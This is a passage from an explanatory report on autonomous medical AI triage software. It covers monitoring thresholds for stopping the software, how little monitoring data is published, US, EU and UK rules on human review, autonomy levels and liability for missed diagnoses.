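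NHS England makes an exception for patients with black or brown skin, recommending that the second reader be kept for them throughout a three-year period of evidence gathering. The data from Thomas and colleagues support this caution, because they include only one confirmed skin cancer among 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in patients with the two darkest skin types. DERM referred that cancer correctly, but a miss rate can't be estimated from one case.

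### Tightening the threshold or stopping

Monitoring protects patients only if someone has decided beforehand what to do when performance gets worse. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for ultrasound staff, recommends that departments specify in advance which events require them to reassess or suspend an AI tool.

Published limits vary in what they measure. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) proposes a negative predictive value of 99% for melanoma, based on the 98.9% that dermatologists achieve face to face. This would be a loose trigger for stopping. In one of the groups that Thomas and colleagues studied, version B labeled 1,430 lesions benign and missed no melanomas, but the limit would have allowed it to miss 14, a quarter of the 58 in the group. DERM's own targets limit missed cancers more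 strictly, at 95% sensitivity for melanoma and 90% for some less dangerous lesions.

Moscow's health department uses a limit on technical flaws, such as a label placed outside the lungs. Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues (2022), in *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device*, set the limit at 10% of sampled studies, and the average in late 2021 was 13%. Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research*, calculated that 80 studies per batch are enough to tell a 10% flaw rate from a 1% rate. That sample is far too small to detect a rise in misses, especially as Zinchenko and colleagues take only a quarter of their sample from images the software called normal. A quarter of 80 studies is 20, and 20 releases from point A would usually contain no misses even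 after the error rate had doubled.

A graded rule would make sense for the X-ray hospital. Four or five misses in a monthly sample occur in about 13% of ordinary months and 35% of months after the miss rate doubles, which justifies rereading more X-rays but not halting releases. If there are six or more, the hospital should stop releases until someone finds the cause. Lowering the threshold is reasonable if the missed X-rays scored close to it, but it won't help much if the software gives a new type of image meaninglessly low scores, in which case the hospital should stop releasing images from the scanner concerned.

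Stopping the software also doesn't help patients whose X-rays it has already released. If the alarm comes after 4.7 months, the software will have released more than 9,000 X-rays that nobody has reread, and the hospital will need to call some of those patients.

Sources differ on who acts. At the Mayo Clinic, a steering committee requires a yearly review of every algorithm. Vara's system for mammograms automatically returns a site to full human reading. In Moscow, according to *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the developer is advised to investigate and update the model if the 10% limit is exceeded. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* assigns the investigation to the hospital, working with the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians.

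A group that large can't meet on the day of an alarm. It is safer to let one named clinician stop releases alone and to require the group's agreement to restart them, because the hospital benefits from high coverage and the vendor from continued use. But the clinician's authority is of little use if the hospital has already cut its radiologists' hours. If a normal X-ray takes two minutes to read and an abnormal one takes four, stopping at point A adds 76 hours of reading a month, increasing the radiologists' reading time by 23%.

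### How much becomes public

Hospitals and vendors rarely publish monitoring results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls existing monitoring "manual, sporadic, and reactive" and cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan. That figure comes from a 2021 review and may have improved since. In the interviews behind *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. Most answers therefore described how participants had first evaluated their software, often by comparing its results with radiologists' reports, which released cases do not have. Cook and colleagues found few if any published accounts of monitoring radiology algorithms in practice.

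DERM is an exception. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* summarizes DERM's performance from December 2023 to the end of 2025. *Response*, the DERM team's reply to a commentary by Anderson and colleagues, describes quarterly reports covering about 30,000 lesions at 11 NHS deployments, with sensitivity above the targets. The team concedes that the commentary was partly right about attrition bias, which arises when some patients drop out of the analysis.

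That bias could grow as hospitals remove the second reader. The published figures cover lesions with a final diagnosis, which for benign lesions usually comes from a dermatologist. A patient whom DERM discharges on its own has no such diagnosis unless someone rereads the case or the patient comes back. NICE assesses treatments for the NHS, and its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* asks for data from autonomous use. NHS England plans to set up an independent group to advise on which measures to collect.

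## Rules on human review of automated medical decisions

Laws and regulations sometimes restrict when hospitals may let clinicians stop checking cases. These rules mostly concern the clinician's role rather than how often the software is wrong. None of the rules below sets a general limit on the miss rate or the released-case error rate.

| Rule | Products | Binding | Must a clinician review each case? | Numerical error limit |
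|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Software that advises clinicians and doesn't analyze images or signals | The statute is; the FDA's guidance isn't | The clinician must be able to | None |
| US device authorization | Most other software with a medical purpose | Yes | Depends on the product | Only in individual products' trials |
| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | Devices that use generative AI | No | Undecided | None |
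| California's AB 3030 | Clinical messages written by generative AI | Yes | No, but unreviewed messages need a disclaimer | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including many medical devices | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but people must be able to override it | None |
| EU medical-device law | Software with a medical purpose | Yes | Depends on the product | None |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Significant decisions made by software alone | Yes | Usually, unless the patient explicitly consents | None |
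| UK radiation rules | X-rays, CT scans and other exposures | Yes | Yes, as usually interpreted | None |

### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, software with a medical purpose is normally a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on who qualifies. In the version dated January 29, the FDA (2026) lists the statute's four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

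1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes most of the triage products described so far. Software that reads chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs or pictures of moles is a device even if a doctor checks every result. The third condition excludes chatbots that advise patients. Software that releases patients without review can't qualify either, because no professional sees its recommendation.

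The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients the data came from, and what information is missing for the current patient. The clinician also needs time to use this information, so software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt, but it is a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a treatment path can be exempt for chronic back pain but not for back pain after an accident. A model that assigns urgency levels in an emergency department, like Qiang and colleagues', would probably fail the condition for the same reason, although it uses only text and routine measurements.

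The guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Normally the software should offer options, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. A program may therefore draft a report with one diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but it is a device if it also analyzes the image.

The weakness of the fourth condition is that it concerns what a clinician *could* review. FDA warns that automation bias gets worse under time pressure and suggests that some developers may need to do usability testing, but it does not ask developers to show how often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation. In Jabbour's experiment, wrong predictions misled clinicians even though no patient was waiting. A developer could measure how often clinicians catch errors by planting some, as a hospital can with drafts, and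 the result would be better evidence of the review's safety than a description of the algorithm.

### Devices that act alone

Software outside the exemption may still act without a clinician. The FDA authorized IDx-DR to send people home from diabetic eye screening, and decades ago it let AutoPap set aside Pap smears without human review. The uses the agency authorizes for each product determine whether someone must review each case and what numerical limits apply, if any. The 85% sensitivity minimum for IDx-DR applied to that device's trial and doesn't bind the makers of other retinal software.

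The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most came through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This tends to make an older product's performance the standard for new ones, without anyone asking how many missed cases are tolerable. Software that releases chest X-rays without human review would have trouble claiming equivalence to existing triage products, because the regulation defining those products forbids removing cases from the queue.

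### The FDA's questions about generative AI

A chatbot can summarize a record, advise a patient and order a drug in one conversation, so it is hard to assign to one kind of device. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and that it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

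The FDA's discussion paper grades risk on two axes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four steps on the first axis: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second axis is the harm that would follow from relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) reproduces some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Among actions taken without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

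Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't lower its rank on the first axis. Advice to patients may also rank higher on the second, because patients are less able to notice a mistake. For software that decides who needs urgent care, the agency, like trauma surgeons, is considering both the error of sending too many people for care and the error of sending too few. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unnecessary treatment, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust in the warnings among the harms of sending too many.

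The FDA suggests testing such products the way doctors qualify, since a chatbot can't be tested on every question, just as a medical student can't be examined on every possible patient. The software would first undergo benchmark tests in up to ten areas, including whether it recognizes emergencies and whether it defers when it is unsure. False confidence would count as a safety failure in the deferral test. Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, which could mean using old patient records, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians judging real cases, or a prospective study. According to Innolitics, not every product would need a prospective study.

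The FDA's discussion paper doesn't set a passing threshold. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency hasn't stated how much evidence it would expect at each position on the two axes. Lenz objects that developers need to know how to derive their acceptance criteria before they can discuss testing methods.

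For outputs with no single right answer, one suggestion is to use either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice" as the standard. The choice between them would matter a lot. In Plesner's second study, when software missed as many abnormal chest X-rays as radiologists did, its mistakes were more serious. Regulators who judged such software against typical practice would need to compare critical misses separately.

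### Less evidence before launch, more afterward

The suggestion that would most affect error budgets is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if its maker monitors it more closely afterward. The maker could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favors the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Lenz notes that an earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after launch to fill some gaps, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept such data.

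For software that releases patients, the trade is sound only if monitoring catches problems quickly. If the hospital in the X-ray example reread a tenth of its releases, it would take nearly five months to notice that the error rate had doubled. A hospital that accepted weaker evidence at launch would therefore need to reread far more than a tenth at first. The trade is easier to defend for software whose output a clinician still approves, as long as the clinician's corrections are recorded.

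The FDA's comment period on generative AI-enabled medical devices closed on October 19. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments, and that the agency plans to develop a policy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, had told STAT that the goal was "formal policy guidance," with a general document and narrower ones on particular topics. That may take a while, since Covington recalls that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance only years later.

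In the meantime, the agency is deciding product by product, and the generative products it has favored keep a clinician in charge. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model for conversation but makes decisions by a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. In 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist. That status speeds up review but isn't permission to sell.

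FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes a pilot that already tests a version of the trade. It covers devices used under a new Medicare payment model for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, back pain and depression, and isn't specific to generative AI. The agency expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and may let them supply a device before authorizing it. In return, the manufacturers collect data on patients' outcomes and are expected to apply for authorization later.

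To protect patients, the device may be used only alongside treatment that a clinician supervises, and it must not pose a potential for serious risk. Manufacturers propose their own performance goals and might, for example, report on progress every six months. They can also ask the agency not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. Rule-out triage for cancer would be unlikely to qualify, because a missed cancer can be fatal.

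### Messages from a clinic

Several US states now mention AI in their laws regulating the practice of medicine. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. They must tell the patient in each message that AI generated it and how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

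Human review is therefore optional under this law, but a clinic that reviews its messages can omit the disclaimer. This gives clinics a reason to review them, though perhaps only briefly, because the law sets no standard for the review. A doctor can approve a draft in three seconds, and the patient will get no notice. The law also does not cover chatbots that technology companies offer directly to the public.

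Other states go further. A Texas law of 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. In the same year, Illinois prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care. California's SB 1120, which applies to insurers, allows only a qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary but places no such condition on approvals. It therefore requires human review where a mistake would leave a patient without care. The same approach would suit rule-out triage, where that mistake is a wrong release, which autonomous software makes without review.

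### Oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system. Other articles require hospitals to assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. Developers must also state the system's accuracy, but the Act doesn't set a minimum.

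This does not require a clinician to approve each case. The strongest evidence is that Article 14 does require people to confirm individual results from remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. The legislators evidently knew how to write such a rule but didn't write one for medicine. A hospital that monitors released cases and has a named clinician who can halt the software could plausibly comply, though no court has decided this for triage.

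Two groups of medical AI count as high-risk. One is software that needs outside assessment under medical-device law, which covers most diagnostic products. The other is software for listed sensitive uses, which include triaging emergency patients. The duties were to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these dates are now December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively.

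Until then and afterward, the main rules are in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, and an independent body then has to assess it. The law allows autonomous products, as the certification of Vara's mammography software shows. It also contains something close to an error budget. Manufacturers must say in advance how often they expect certain kinds of incidents and how they will detect a statistically significant increase, and they must report any such increase. But manufacturers choose the expected rate themselves, and a missed tumor isn't counted as an incident if nobody discovers it.

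Data protection law also restricts automated decisions, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it affects them significantly. Sending someone home from a cancer clinic seems significant enough to count. For decisions based on health data, the main exception is the patient's explicit consent. Britain relaxed its version of this article in 2025 but kept the restriction for health data. A hospital planning its coverage has to allow for patients who refuse consent, as some did in the skin cancer pathway, and for the time clinicians need to see them.

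### Britain's radiation rules

In Britain, whether software may release a patient without human review depends partly on whether the image was made with ionising radiation. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require hospitals to record a clinical evaluation of every exposure. An "operator," whom the employer must train and formally entitle to the task, does the evaluation. The regulations don't mention AI, but the usual interpretation is that only a human can be trained and entitled, so a human has to evaluate every X-ray. Photographing a mole involves no ionising radiation, which helps explain why NHS hospitals can use DERM autonomously while a human must still sign off the results of chest X-ray software.

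This distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, because missing a melanoma can be as dangerous as missing a lung tumor. The British rules could also be interpreted differently. They implement a European directive that also makes practitioners responsible for the clinical evaluation of each exposure, yet ChestLink reports most X-rays by itself at a clinic in Lithuania, which is bound by the same directive.

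A rule that a human must evaluate each image does not guarantee that the person evaluating it will be competent to do so. In 2017 inspectors found that a hospital in Portsmouth had left more than 20,000 chest X-rays in a year without a formal review by a radiologist or a suitably trained clinician. The hospital had expected junior doctors to look at them. Some patients with lung cancer suffered serious harm.

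*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on September 10 by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, makes non-binding recommendations on how the rules should change. The commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write in the foreword that patients and the public consistently stressed the importance of human oversight. They add that people accepted that AI would be used in healthcare and mostly debated how to use it.

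The commission proposes staged authorization. For rule-out triage, a regulator could require a set number of confirmed cases before each increase in autonomy. For example, software might act alone only after 299 consecutive checked releases without a miss. That would set a numerical threshold for the "local confidence" that NHS England asks for before hospitals drop the second reader for DERM.

### Five levels of autonomy

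These laws use "human oversight" for everything from reading each image to holding the off switch. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels to separate them. (The examples in the table are not theirs.)

| Level | Role of the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | Finding the relevant guideline |
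| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends | Marking a suspicious chest X-ray for the radiologist |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person approves in each case | Utah's prescription renewals while physicians review every order |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval of each case | Releasing low-scoring X-rays |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts its own scope | None of the products described so far |

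The important boundary for an error budget is between A2 and A3, where clinicians stop approving individual cases. Up to A2, a clinician can in principle stop each mistake, but from A3 the hospital relies on monitoring and on evidence gathered beforehand. Liu and Liu recommend two documents for this. One records what the software may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital defines what a nurse may do. The other gives the evidence for allowing it and the remaining risks. They also want hospitals to be able to withdraw the software's autonomy when conditions change.

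Each level applies to one action in one workflow. Software that moves a suspected stroke to the front of the queue only advises on the diagnosis, but nobody approves the reordering, so for that action it is arguably at A3. A hospital could also release some X-rays at A3 and keep those from a new scanner at A2. Liu and Liu don't treat higher levels as a goal. The scheme is a proposal, and they say that others still need to test whether people classify systems consistently and whether using it improves care.

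The American Medical Association (AMA) scheme for billing codes distinguishes between degrees of autonomy in a way that Liu and Liu's five levels don't. At its lowest autonomous level, a physician must act before the software's conclusion takes effect. At the highest, the software starts the treatment and a physician must act to stop it. A release that takes effect after 24 hours unless a radiologist objects therefore looks like supervision, but would amount to no review on a busy day.

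### What professional bodies want

Most medical organizations want a doctor to approve decisions. The American College of Physicians said in 2024 that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not replace it. The World Medical Association called in 2025 for a "physician in the loop." The two main American radiology societies wrote to the FDA in 2020 that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Their letter predates most studies of rule-out triage, but the silent trials and early deployments have only partly addressed its concerns.

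Doctors who treat diabetes have been more welcoming. The American Diabetes Association accepts FDA-authorized AI as an alternative to conventional screening for diabetic eye disease, and since 2021 there has been a billing code for software that does this without a physician's interpretation. One reason is that IDx-DR was tested in a prospective trial in ordinary clinics before it went on sale. Another is probably self-interest, since eye-screening software that finds more disease sends patients to ophthalmologists, while software that clears chest X-rays takes paid work away from radiologists. The radiologists' objections may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to judge those objections on the evidence about missed disease.

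### Reviewing every case or overseeing the system

The best argument for reviewing every case is that it protects against mistakes nobody thought to measure. A radiologist can notice a finding the software wasn't built to detect, or take the referral into account. If a scanner upgrade suddenly lowers every score, the radiologist can still see a tumor. Review also provides second opinions on low-scoring cases, which mostly stop once those cases are released without review.

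Small clinics have another reason to keep human review. A clinic that takes 200 X-rays a month, 5% of them abnormal, would need about two and a half years to collect the 299 abnormal cases required to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Statistical oversight of the system is therefore close to impossible for such a clinic unless it pools data with others.

One argument for system-level oversight is that a reviewer who approves releases one patient at a time can't tell whether the error rate has risen from 0.9% to 1.8%. Detecting that change requires a count across hundreds of patients. Laboratories already use system-level oversight when they release blood results automatically and monitor the analyzer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight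 such policies expect. He also argued that requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. He proposed that before institutions introduce an algorithm, they should justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works.

A review catches more of the software's errors when the reviewer reads the X-rays independently. In the X-ray example, the software at point A releases 20 abnormal X-rays among 2,260. A radiologist who reads all 2,260 afresh and catches 80% of abnormalities would find 16 of them, or one for every 141 X-rays read. A radiologist who glances at the software's verdict and signs might find four. Both reviews satisfy a rule that requires only a signature, but the second uses the radiologist's time and still leaves most of the missed abnormalities undetected.

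Hospitals can combine the two kinds of oversight. Current rules generally don't require evidence that either works, but a legislator could. A hospital that keeps case-by-case review would then have to show what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. A hospital that gives up that review would have to show an upper bound on the error rate among released cases and how quickly it would notice a change in that rate.

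### Who answers for a miss

A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis in the US usually has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care. When AI has examined the same image, jurors may compare the doctor with the software. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard et al., 2025) tested this on 1,334 American adults. Each read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts varied at random in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

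| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The same, and jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more culpable for overruling a correct alarm, and it helped the radiologist little if the AI had made the same mistake. Telling participants about false alarms removed the effect for the brain bleed but made only a small difference for the cancer. In a follow-up by the same group, about 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the result.

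The participants read short descriptions online and never deliberated, heard experts or saw a lawyer challenge the evidence, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The direction of the effect is still a concern, because a radiologist who expects blame for overruling the software has a reason to accept its false alarms, which means more scans and biopsies for healthy people. A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording the software's false alarm rate and having radiologists save their first opinion.

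The law is less settled when the software releases a patient by itself. Because no clinician read the image, the patient would have to argue that the hospital was negligent in choosing or monitoring the software, or that the product was defective. 510(k) clearance gives manufacturers little protection from such suits in state courts. In the EU, a revised directive covering products sold from December 9, 2026 treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove negligence. A miss isn't automatically a defect if the software performed as well as its maker had claimed.

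Since 2019, the AMA has held that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance for them. This would give developers a financial reason to keep misses down, and insurers a reason to ask for the error rate. The policy fits less well when a hospital raises the threshold above the developer's recommendation to save more work. A contract should then make the hospital liable for the additional misses.

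Writing down an error budget could create legal risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish carmakers for weighing the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save. A hospital's lawyers might fear the same reaction to a memo that accepts one miss in every 100 ill patients. But any hospital that releases patients accepts some misses, whether or not it writes down how many. Without a record, it would have trouble showing that it had compared the software's misses with those of its own radiologists.
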